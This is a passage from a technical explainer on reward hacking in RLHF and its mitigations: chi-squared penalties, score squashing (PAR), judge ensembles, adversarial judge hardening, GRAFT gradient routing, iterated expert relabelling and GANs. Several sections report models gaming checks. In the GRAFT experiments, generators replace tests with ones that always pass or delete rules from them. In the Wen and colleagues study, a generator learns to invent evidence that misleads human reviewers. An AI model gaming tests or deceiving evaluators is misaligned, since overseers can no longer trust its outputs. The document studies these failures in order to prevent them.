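*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the penalty but changes the divergence. Its definition of reward hacking is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. A proxy only has to correlate with the gold reward on the reference policy's own outputs, and hacking means ending up with a lower gold reward than the reference policy had.

Let ρ be that correlation, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. The theorem says

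gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which for single answers is

χ² = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1.

If the right-hand side is positive, the generator has improved, whatever form the judge's errors take. For best-of-n with no ties, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The table applies the theorem to a judge with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.7.

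| Stories drawn | Proxy gain | Subtracted term | Guaranteed gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | −0.23 |

The guarantee is strongest at four draws and disappears by 16. It is very conservative because it covers the worst possible errors. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gain from 16 draws would be about 1.24.

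The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² during training instead of the KL divergence. The two penalties differ most on rare outputs. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, while χ² averages the ratio itself. An output that is 1,000 times as probable as before contributes about 7 to the KL average and 1,000 to the χ² average. Raising the share of one-in-a-billion outputs to 1%, as in the heavy-tailed example, adds only 0.15 nats of KL but gives a χ² of 100,000. If the reference policy's scores have finite variance, a policy can therefore no longer gain an enormous score with almost no penalty.

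In practice the improvement for language models was small. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths with five random seeds each and reported the median gold reward at the best strength.

| Training | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

The two penalties differ by 0.13, which is less than the spread between seeds with the KL penalty. Either one is far better than none. But the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters when nobody can measure the gold reward to tune the strength.

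The larger gains came from tasks with many steps. A policy for giving insulin to simulated diabetics could give only slightly less than normal at every dose, yet move the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached worked much better than penalising changes in each dose, which failed to beat the reference policy. The two penalties are the same for a generator that writes one story and stops, but they would differ for an agent that revises a draft over many turns.

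### Capping or squashing the score

In the KL table, most of the damage comes from the judge's score of 5 for self-praising stories. If developers cap scores at 2 and keep β at 0.5, these stories no longer outscore good ones, and their share falls from 78% to 0.9%. The share of good stories rises to 85%, and the average gold reward rises from 0.41 to 1.84.

A hard cap requires knowing where scores stop being trustworthy. Fu and colleagues use a smooth curve, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

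reward = σ( r − r_ref ),

where r_ref is the judge's score for a reference output on the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new output beats the reference. If the reference is a fair story with a score of 0, a fair candidate gets 0.50, a good one 0.88 and a self-praising one 0.99. The three-point lead has shrunk to 0.11.

The curve is steepest where the candidate and reference score equally, which is roughly where training starts. It flattens as scores rise, so the generator gets progressively less extra reward for raising its score in the range where the judge is least reliable. Bounded rewards also help PPO's value estimator, which predicts poorly when rewards vary enormously.

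The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each result with the reference policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
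| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Judge with averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Judge with length removed (ODIN) | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping probably failed because the cap rose as training raised the running mean. In a separate test, a fixed cap did reduce reward hacking. The table shows results for the generator at the end of the run, and some of the methods that failed would have done better if training had stopped earlier.

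PAR also makes early stopping easier. Its reward levels off, and the win rate was still high at about that point, so a plateau in the reward is a usable signal to stop training.

The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value estimator to destabilise. *Mitigations for Reward Hacking*, a researcher's blog post, calls PAR largely redundant with GRPO, which seems too strong. In a group of two fair stories, one good story and one self-praising story, with raw scores of 0, 0, 2 and 5, the good story's advantage is only 0.12. Squashing the scores raises it to 0.73 and lowers the self-praising story's advantage from 1.59 to 1.24.

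Capping or squashing the judge's scores cannot put a better story above a worse one that the judge prefers, so the self-praising story still gets the largest advantage in the group. Squashing doesn't change which story best-of-n picks, because it keeps the scores in the same order, and a cap can only add ties.

### Scoring with several judges

Changing the order of the outputs requires more information, which can come from another judge. In an ensemble, several judges score each output, and a rule combines their scores. Suppose three judges score two stories out of 10.

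| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 8, 9, 2 | 6, 5, 6 |
| Mean | 6.33 | 5.67 |
| Standard deviation | 3.09 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 |
| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | 4.79 | 5.43 |

Story A has the higher mean, but the two cautious rules rank story B first, the last one only when the multiplier λ exceeds about 0.25. These rules help if story A contains a trick that inflates only two of the judges' scores, but they also discard story A if it is excellent but unusual and one judge scores it too low.

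Coste and colleagues subtract the variance instead of the standard deviation, which punishes large disagreements more severely. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all these rules except the standard-deviation version from one formula,

cautious score = −β · log( average over judges of exp(−r/β) ),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. When β is very large, this is the mean, and when it is close to zero, it is the minimum. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. A developer who loosens the KL penalty should therefore also penalise disagreement more. At β = 2, story A gets 4.04 and story B 5.61.

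These methods work only if the judges' scores are on a common scale. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed level, so the minimum might come from whichever judge scores that topic lowest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty during the judges' training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using Gao and colleagues' experimental design. Each ensemble had five judges trained on the same data, differing only in random seed. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

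With best-of-n at up to 12,500 draws, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single judge. Ensembles that took the minimum of the judges' scores or penalised their variance did not overoptimise, but those that took the plain mean did when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single judge needed, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance.

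### Errors that every judge shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 judges per size and task. The judges' accuracies on ordinary test data were within about a percentage point of each other, but two judges with different pretraining chose different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time.

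Judges that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on their mistakes, so ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better. When the largest of these judges chose the best of several summaries, a single judge's picks beat the reference policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining. The rule for combining the judges' scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

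Reinforcement learning still found flaws that all the judges shared.

| Task | What the generator learned despite the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful answers | About 50% of answers became lists, against about 8% in the preference data |
| Summaries judged on quality | Length doubled, as did the longest sequence copied from the source |
| Summaries judged on accuracy | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

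Coste and colleagues' ensembles looked more successful than Eisenstein and colleagues' partly because the two groups measured success differently. Coste and colleagues used a simulated gold reward, which can miss habits such as overusing lists, while Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such habits by hand. Among Eisenstein and colleagues' automatic measures, a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than a larger judge that had.

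Simple arithmetic shows why more judges don't solve this. If each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of c, the variance of the average error over k judges is

σ² · [ c + (1 − c)/k ].

With c = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and infinitely many would reduce it by only 50%. Later theory supports the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising against a growing ensemble leads to the best policy if the judges' errors average out to zero, but to the best policy for the biased reward if they share a bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges reveals only errors particular to one judge. If all three judges reward a closing note of self-praise, their scores agree and the cautious rules subtract nothing.

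Disagreement between judges is also a poor guide to quality among ordinary outputs. In a test by Bukharin and colleagues, the gap between two judges' scores had almost no correlation with gold reward (−0.05) on the reference policy's answers, but a correlation of −0.70 on answers generated to make the judges disagree. Penalising every small disagreement therefore adds noise, but large disagreements are worth checking.

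Another obstacle to using ensembles is that five judges need about five times the memory and computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble whose members share one network except for the final layer, and uses their lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single judge. WARM, one of the methods in the PAR comparison, averages the weights of several fine-tuned judges into one model. All three save computation by starting from the same pretrained network, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the source of shared errors.

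### Adding exploits to the judge's training data

If developers know about a flaw, they can train it out of the judge. For the self-praising stories, they could take several hundred exemplars, add a closing note to each, and train the judge to prefer the original. *Mitigations for Reward Hacking* describes a related method called PRISM, which adds

α × (score of the original − score of the altered version)²

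to the judge's loss for each kind of alteration. The judge then learns to give both versions the same score. This suits changes that make no difference to quality, such as filler phrases, but developers still have to list them.

Bukharin and colleagues automated the search. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a second generator to attack the judge. The attacker earns

(target judge's score) − λ · (second judge's score),

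with λ between 8 and 12, provided the target judge scores the answer above the reference policy's average. If not, it earns a much lower reward. Training thus moves the attacker towards answers that the target judge rates highly and the second judge rates very badly.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models. In 79% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model, people agreed that the higher-scoring answer was worse. One judge gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred little or not at all between judges, so a list of one judge's flaws is of limited use for another.

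The researchers then paired about 1,000 such answers with above-average answers from the reference policy, labelled the attack in each pair as worse, and retrained the judge from scratch. This needed no human labelling. They attacked the new judge in the same way, added the new attacks to the training data, and retrained again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

Generators trained with the hardened judges kept improving on the reference policy for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary judges, but their best results were only slightly better. Hardening raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the generators worse, perhaps because the attacks were similar and the judge overfitted to them.

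The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. It also has the same weakness as an ensemble, because the attacker gets no reward for an answer that fools both judges. The attacks failed after two rounds, which shows that this search had run out of exploits, but a different search might still find some.

A separate detector can lower the scores of some exploits without retraining the judge. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, which the same blog post describes, an auditor learns to tell exploits from genuinely good answers. The judge's score is then multiplied by the auditor's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the answer is genuine. This makes sense only for positive scores. If a hacked story scored −3 and the auditor's confidence were 0.1, multiplying would raise the score to −0.3.

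### Removing length and style from the score

Bias towards length is the best-known flaw, so it has its own remedies. The simplest is to measure how much the score rises with length among the exemplars and subtract that amount. Suppose scores rise by 2 points per 1,000 words, and a 1,000-word story scores 6 while an 1,800-word story scores 7. The longer story loses 1.6 points for its extra 800 words, which leaves it with 5.4, below the shorter one.

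This assumes that length adds nothing to quality. If the longer exemplars are better, the correction removes useful information along with the bias. A straight-line correction may also be wrong for stories much longer than any exemplar.

ODIN instead trains a judge with two outputs, one that follows length and one that should be independent of it, and uses only the second to train the generator. Fu and colleagues found that a generator trained this way gave the longest answers of any method they tested, about four times the original length, and won none of the comparisons. Making the score uncorrelated with length on the judge's training data evidently did not keep it uncorrelated during optimisation. Other researchers have had better results with ODIN, so the failure may be specific to this setting.

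InfoRM, another method in the blog post, makes the judge score a compressed summary of each output. The summary keeps what predicts the labels and discards the rest, so nobody has to name the features to remove. But if length predicts the labels in the exemplars, the summary can keep length information.

### Confining what the generator learns from hacks

Lowering the reward whenever an exploit detector flags an output can train the generator to use the exploits the detector misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that instead uses the detector to control which parameters learn from a flagged output, leaving the output's reward unchanged.

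GRAFT adds two sets of new parameters to a frozen language model, a "retain" set for wanted behaviour and a "forget" set for hacks.

| Output | What training updates |
|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both sets |
| Flagged as a hack | Only the forget set, with double strength |
| From a separate task that allows no hacks | Only the retain set, with the forget set switched off |

After training, developers delete the forget set. Training has not pushed the generator to avoid the detector, because being flagged never lowered its reward.

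The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The generator had to return both a solution and the code that tests it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing a rule from the test, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The detector caught only the first kind.

With a penalty for flagged answers, the generator stopped replacing the test and instead removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the detector would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the generator replaced the test in up to 38% of answers during training, but deleting the forget set reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero. Its solve rate was then about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible. When the researchers updated both sets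 on every answer and deleted one at the end, the generator still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing was necessary.

Why GRAFT also removes hacks that the detector misses is less clear. In the puzzle, the generator was already earning full reward from the detectable hack, so finding others would have added little. That cannot explain every result, since in some smaller tasks undetectable hacks appeared throughout training and deleting the forget set still suppressed them. The forget set may learn something common to both kinds of hack, but Ward and colleagues say their evidence for this is limited.

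They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When a prompt then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT version never did, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods rarely cheated, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run.

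Ward and colleagues report several ways GRAFT can fail. If the generator comes to produce only hacks during training, it has no honest answers left to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the forget set and be lost when it is deleted. GRAFT also often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty. Leaving out the hack-free task made no significant difference in the puzzle, but it cut performance on the intended task almost to zero in two of six small test environments. Finally, deleting the forget set doesn't remove undetected hacks that have too little in common with the detected ones.

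Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice. The reinforcement-learning experiments used single-answer tasks, models of up to 8 billion parameters and detectors with simple, fixed rules. A rule could catch a story that ends by praising itself, but spotting a moral spelled out in the last paragraph would probably take a language model. They have not tested GRAFT with such a detector.

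## Collecting fresh labels and retraining the judge

A frozen judge never learns about the new kinds of output that the generator starts producing during training. Iterated relabelling corrects this. Developers train the generator against the judge for a while, pause, have experts label a sample of its current outputs, update the judge with those labels, and resume training.

### Why the labels have to be fresh

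The judge in the earlier example learned from stories of 500 to 1,500 words that longer is better. More labels on stories in that range would not correct this preference, but a few labels on 3,000-word stories would directly contradict it. Training compares only the stories that the generator currently writes, so the judge needs to rank those correctly.

Developers still need to train the judge on the old labels as well as the new ones. Suppose they refit the straight line using only stories of 2,500 to 3,500 words, so that a story of x thousand words scores 8.92 − 2x. A 500-word story then scores 7.92, although its quality is 1.75, and the generator starts writing ever shorter stories. The judge can learn that quality rises and then falls with length only if it is trained on labels from both ranges and is flexible enough to fit a curve.

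### Early versions of the loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues kept collecting labels and retraining the judge while the agent learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared clips of the agent one or two seconds long, the judge trained on their comparisons, and the agent trained on the judge's scores. When they instead collected all the labels at the start, results were poor. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

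*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applied the loop to chat assistants. The judges were least reliable at high scores, probably because they had seen few answers that good. The researchers therefore had their best generators write answers for people to label, trained new judges and generators, and repeated the process.

One of their experiments compared two judges, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first judge's comparisons were mostly of answers from models that had not yet trained against a judge. Two-thirds of the second judge's comparisons involved answers that a judge had selected or that came from generators already trained in the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the generator trained with the second judge, so the gain came from which answers people had labelled.

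*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes four rounds of collecting labels and retraining the judge, with a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gap between the judge's reward and the gold reward narrowed each round, but improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Training each new judge on all the labels so far worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample from every round. Averaging the judges from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least with small judges.

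Rounds can also be much shorter. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the judge and the generator after every 64 labels, which again came from a reward model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched conventional training on 200,000. Earlier methods that updated continuously tended to collapse partway through training. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the generator.

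### Two tasks and a stand-in expert

Ye and Benton studied how far the loop can reduce the number of expert labels needed for two tasks, writing short stories and planning experiments. In the planning task, the generator reads a proposal for AI alignment research and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which should take one researcher about a week.

| | Short stories | Experiment plans |
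|---|---|---|
| Generator, and starting point for the judge | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in for the expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training prompts | 500 topics | About 300 proposals |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |

The stronger model used as the expert writes a detailed critique of each output before scoring it out of 100. The judge starts as the same model as the generator, so the expert is much more capable than both.

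The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(final score − starting score) / (score after training directly on the expert − starting score).

The expert, Opus, supplies all these scores. A story generator that gains 13.7 of the possible 39 points has recovered 35% of the gap. The ceiling depends partly on judgement, because Ye and Benton stopped the direct training by hand when the generator's outputs began to become too similar. It also includes any points the generator gained by exploiting flaws in the expert's scoring. Recovering 100% of the gap means that Opus scores the stories as highly as those from direct training, but human readers might not agree that they are equally good.

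| Judge | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer labels | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Two graded examples per prompt | About 35%, with about 5,000 labels | No improvement |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, fewer labels | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, more labels | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

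The unimproved judge received the same grading instructions as the expert. The generators overoptimised it within a few hundred training steps. The percentages come from the last version of each generator saved before the expert's scores for its outputs began to fall.

### Changing the judge's prompt

A strong model wrote each rubric by reading ten stories with both the expert's and the judge's grades, looking for where the two differed, and turning the expert's priorities into instructions. Ye and Benton produced 20 rubrics this way, tested them on 800 expert-graded stories, and combined the best three. They then trained the generator in blocks of 50 steps and had the expert grade 100 new stories after each block. If the scores had clearly fallen, they produced new rubrics.

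The rubrics themselves needed very few labels. Most of the roughly 3,000 expert grades in the story run were used to choose between rubrics and check for overoptimisation.

Almost all the improvement came in the first of four rounds. After that, new rubrics no longer raised the expert's scores, and the judge gave nearly every story close to full marks. Ye and Benton suggest that changing the prompt corrects the judge less and less once the generator has optimised against it. This fits their measurements, in which the judge generally agreed with the expert less on the optimised stories than on the original ones, even with a rubric based on fresh gradings.

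In the plan setting, the judge with rubrics did no better than the unimproved judge. Haiku 4.5 was already a much better grader than Qwen3-8B, so written guidance may have helped it less.

Graded examples were mostly less useful. When the prompt contained the same five examples for every topic, the generator overoptimised the judge even faster than with rubrics. Examples specific to each topic worked better for stories but did not help with plans.

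### Fine-tuning on the expert's critiques

The more successful method changed the judge's weights by training it to reproduce the expert's critique and score, first on outputs from the reference policy and then on fresh outputs at fixed intervals. For stories, Ye and Benton tried three retraining schedules.

| Schedule | Labels at the start | Labels per update | Training steps between updates | Gap recovered |
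|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |

The two lighter schedules fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which different settings might have prevented. The first batch cannot shrink much further, because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the judge agree with the expert less than before. The judge clearly improved only after several passes over thousands of critiques.

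Ye and Benton also trained a new generator from scratch against each round's judge. Training against the first-round judge, which had seen only outputs from the reference policy, did not recover the full gap, but training against the second- and third-round judges did. All three judges agreed with the expert about equally well near the reference policy, but after several hundred steps the later judges agreed with the expert more. The later judges had also seen more labels in total, so this comparison is less controlled than the 2022 experiment, which used equal numbers of labels.

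The expert can give a critique instead of a score. In another version, the judge saw the expert's critique of each story, but not the expert's score, when grading it. Ye and Benton discarded any grading that mentioned the critique, then trained the judge to produce the remaining gradings without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap with the same number of labels as the ultra-light schedule.

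### Why numbers alone did worse

Ye and Benton trained another story judge on the expert's scores without the critiques, using as many labels as the heavy schedule used. The generator overoptimised this judge within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert on current stories, but it soon collapsed again.

A likely reason is that a critique identifies what was wrong with a story, which a score of 40 doesn't show. Clichés, a muddled plot and an abrupt ending may all predict low scores in the same batch, and a judge trained only on scores can rely on whichever is easiest to detect.

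However, the judges differed in more than their labels. The judge trained on scores gave a number immediately, while the others wrote an assessment first, as the expert did. Raychev et al. and Liu et al. both found that judges did better when they worked the same way as the gold model, which may explain part of the difference here.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that when language-model judges picked the better of two answers, 20% to 30% of their correct verdicts came with flawed reasoning. A judge choosing between two answers can often be right by luck, and training on verdicts alone rewards lucky guesses. The researchers added a bonus when a judge's main criticisms matched those a person had written. Judges trained with the bonus outperformed judges trained on verdicts alone, though the researchers did not optimise a generator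 against the judges in that comparison.

Critiques are harder to collect than ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trains its philosophy judge on ratings partly because experts find it much harder to write out good reasoning than to rate an argument. Wang and colleagues collected critiques for part of the data and trained another model to predict the bonus for the rest. They kept updating that model as the judge changed, and the result was about as good as having human critiques for all the data.

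### Choosing which outputs to label

Ye and Benton found that using scarce labels on outputs that confuse the judge did not improve its agreement with the expert compared with random selection. They tried choosing the outputs whose scores varied most when the judge graded them ten times, and choosing those on which the judge and the expert disagreed most about the advantage. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same examples than between the selection methods. The test covered only rubrics and graded examples, which use five to ten outputs at a time, so it is weak evidence about choosing thousands for fine-tuning.

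Other results are mixed. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which several copies of the judge disagreed, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in an online form of DPO, where pairs come from the current generator. The method chose prompts on which the generator was least certain, then pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. It improved win rate little or not at all over random selection, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was for one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

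Selection worked much better in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), where it matched or beat standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Its best methods also favoured pairs with a large predicted difference, but the candidates came from 30 language models. Such a varied pool contains many uninformative pairs that selection can avoid. Stories by one generator on one topic are more alike, so choosing among them helps less.

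Asghari and colleagues used the judge's uncertainty to choose pairs from a single generator. Their tenfold saving is the strongest evidence for selection in that setting, but it also includes the benefit of continuous updates. For a story generator, random choice is a reasonable default. The average grade of a random sample also estimates the generator's current quality, while a sample chosen for difficulty gives a biased estimate.

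### Tracking agreement during training

Experts cannot grade every batch, but grading a sample can show whether the judge still agrees with them on the stories the generator is writing. Ye and Benton measure this agreement by correlating the judge's advantages with the expert's for each topic, then averaging the correlations.

The argument for this measure looks at one small training step. Suppose the step changes the probability of each story y in proportion to the judge's advantage:

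Δπ(y) ≈ η · π(y) · A_judge(y),

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding them up gives

change in average expert score ≈ η · average of [ A_judge(y) · R_expert(y) ].

The judge's advantages average zero on each topic, so subtracting the expert's mean score for the topic doesn't change the expected gain. That gain therefore depends on the covariance between the judge's advantages and the expert's. If the two are positively correlated on a topic, a small enough step should improve the stories on that topic.

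Suppose an expert grades the four lighthouse stories from the GRPO example.

| Story | Judge's score | Judge's advantage | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | −1.23 | 50 |
| B | 58 | −0.31 | 62 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 64 |
| D | 70 | +1.54 | 56 |

The correlation is 0.25, so the next step should help, mainly by making stories like A rarer. Training also makes D more common, even though the expert scores D below average. Once stories like A are gone, the correlation among the other three is −0.92, and further training makes the stories worse.

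A positive correlation therefore doesn't guarantee improvement beyond the next step, and in practice it could fail sooner. In later rounds with rubrics, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's scores fell. A more direct estimate, based on the weight updates, overwhelmingly predicted improvement even when the scores were falling. It once predicted a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton think this may be because quality can collapse much faster than it improves, for example when the generator becomes incoherent or its outputs grow far too long.

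The correlation is more useful for comparing judges. Among judges built by the same method, those with a higher correlation at the start usually trained better generators. A rapid fall in correlation during training is also a sign that the generator is overoptimising the judge. Measuring the correlation reliably takes about 1,000 graded outputs, so it cannot replace small, frequent checks of average quality.

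### A label budget for the story judge

The ultra-light schedule is the most practical one for human readers. In a 2,000-step run with updates after steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500, the generator writes 128,000 stories and readers label 7,500 of them. The labels collected for each update also show whether quality has fallen, so extra checks are needed only halfway between updates and at the end.

Reading a story takes four minutes, and suppose a useful critique takes another six.

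| Task | Stories | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, with critiques | 3,000 | 500 |
| Three updates of 1,500, with critiques | 4,500 | 750 |
| Five checks of 100, grades only | 500 | 33 |
| Total | 8,000 | 1,283 |

Ten readers each working 25 hours a week would finish in just over five weeks. Training would pause for about a week at each update. Grading all 128,000 stories without critiques would take about 8,500 hours, so the schedule cuts the number of labels 17-fold but the readers' time only about 7-fold. With three updates, the heavy schedule would need 50,000 critiques, or about 8,300 hours.

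Checks of 100 stories reveal only fairly large changes. If readers' grades have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the average grades in two checks has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a one-point fall could easily be due to chance.

The first batch provides six stories on each of 500 topics, and each update provides three more. Readers can record a tier in a few seconds, so developers can easily test whether the judge ranks stories correctly. The six minutes are the uncertain part of the budget, because a reader's note will probably be shorter than Opus's critique and may be less useful for training the judge.

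### Where relabelling falls short

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They report that methods differed much more than runs did, but that changing only the random seed could still alter results significantly. The gap between 8% and 80% is therefore more reliable than the exact label savings. Opus is also more consistent than a group of human readers would be, and a judge learning from several readers has to cope with their different tastes.

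Retraining the judge doesn't repair the generator. Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse, which is why their rubric method checks so often. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports the same problem when each round continued from the previous round's generator. The average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the judge had been updated. Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable approach, but it discards what the generator has learned. Developers who save the generator regularly can instead return to the last version that readers judged sound.

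Retraining on fresh labels also depends on experts who can recognise a bad output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check a generator's answer to a question about a long passage. People accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the generator was trained against a judge built for this task and 65% afterwards, although the generator was hardly more accurate. It had learned to invent evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. Fresh labels from these people would have taught the next judge to reward the same tricks.

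That judge had learned from people who worked without a time limit, but they had graded arguments by other people and by GPT-4, not by this generator. Careful labels on those arguments were not enough, and Wen and colleagues did not test careful labels on the generator's own. For stories, developers could give a small random share of each batch to readers with much more time. If these readers' grades fall further below the ordinary readers' grades in each round, the generator is learning to exploit the ordinary readers' haste.

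## Training the judge and the generator against each other

Adversarial training updates the judge without waiting for experts to read and relabel outputs. Developers train the judge to distinguish exemplars from the generator's current outputs, and they reward the generator for outputs that the judge classifies as exemplars. Each label records only where a text came from, so developers can give the judge new labels at every training step.

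### The original game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced this method to generate small images such as handwritten digits. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the judge is called a discriminator. It returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is an exemplar. Both models train on the same quantity,

V = average of log D(x) over exemplars + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated outputs.

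Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it.

Let p(x) be the share of x among the exemplars and q(x) its share among the generator's outputs. For a fixed generator, the discriminator that maximises V is

D*(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) ).

Substituting this into V gives

V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of p and q from an even mixture of the two. It is zero only when p and q are identical. So if the discriminator is always optimal, the generator does best by producing each kind of output exactly as often as it appears in the exemplars, at which point the discriminator returns 0.5 for everything.

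At the start of training, the discriminator rejects the generator's outputs with near certainty. The term log(1 − D) is almost flat there, so the generator gets hardly any signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, which has the same end point but gives much stronger gradients early on.

### Why the discriminator has to keep training

Suppose the exemplars are stories of three kinds, and the generator writes too many adventures.

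| Kind of story | Share of exemplars | Share of generator's stories | Optimal discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure | 50% | 70% | 0.42 |
| Mystery | 30% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Comedy | 20% | 10% | 0.67 |

Comedies score highest only because the generator writes too few of them. If developers freeze the discriminator at this point, the average score is a weighted average of three fixed numbers, and the generator maximises it by writing only comedies. Its average score then rises from 0.48 to 0.67, but its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exemplars also rises, from 0.02 to 0.42 nats out of a possible 0.69. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that when the discriminator isn't optimal, the generator minimises only a lower bound on the divergence, so a step that improves its score may take it further from the exemplars.

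Updating the discriminator removes the reward for writing only comedies. Once the generator writes nothing else, an optimal discriminator's score for comedies falls to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, and its scores for the other two kinds rise to 1. Against an optimal discriminator, the generator's average score can never exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only by matching the exemplars. An average well above 0.5 is a sign that the discriminator is out of date.

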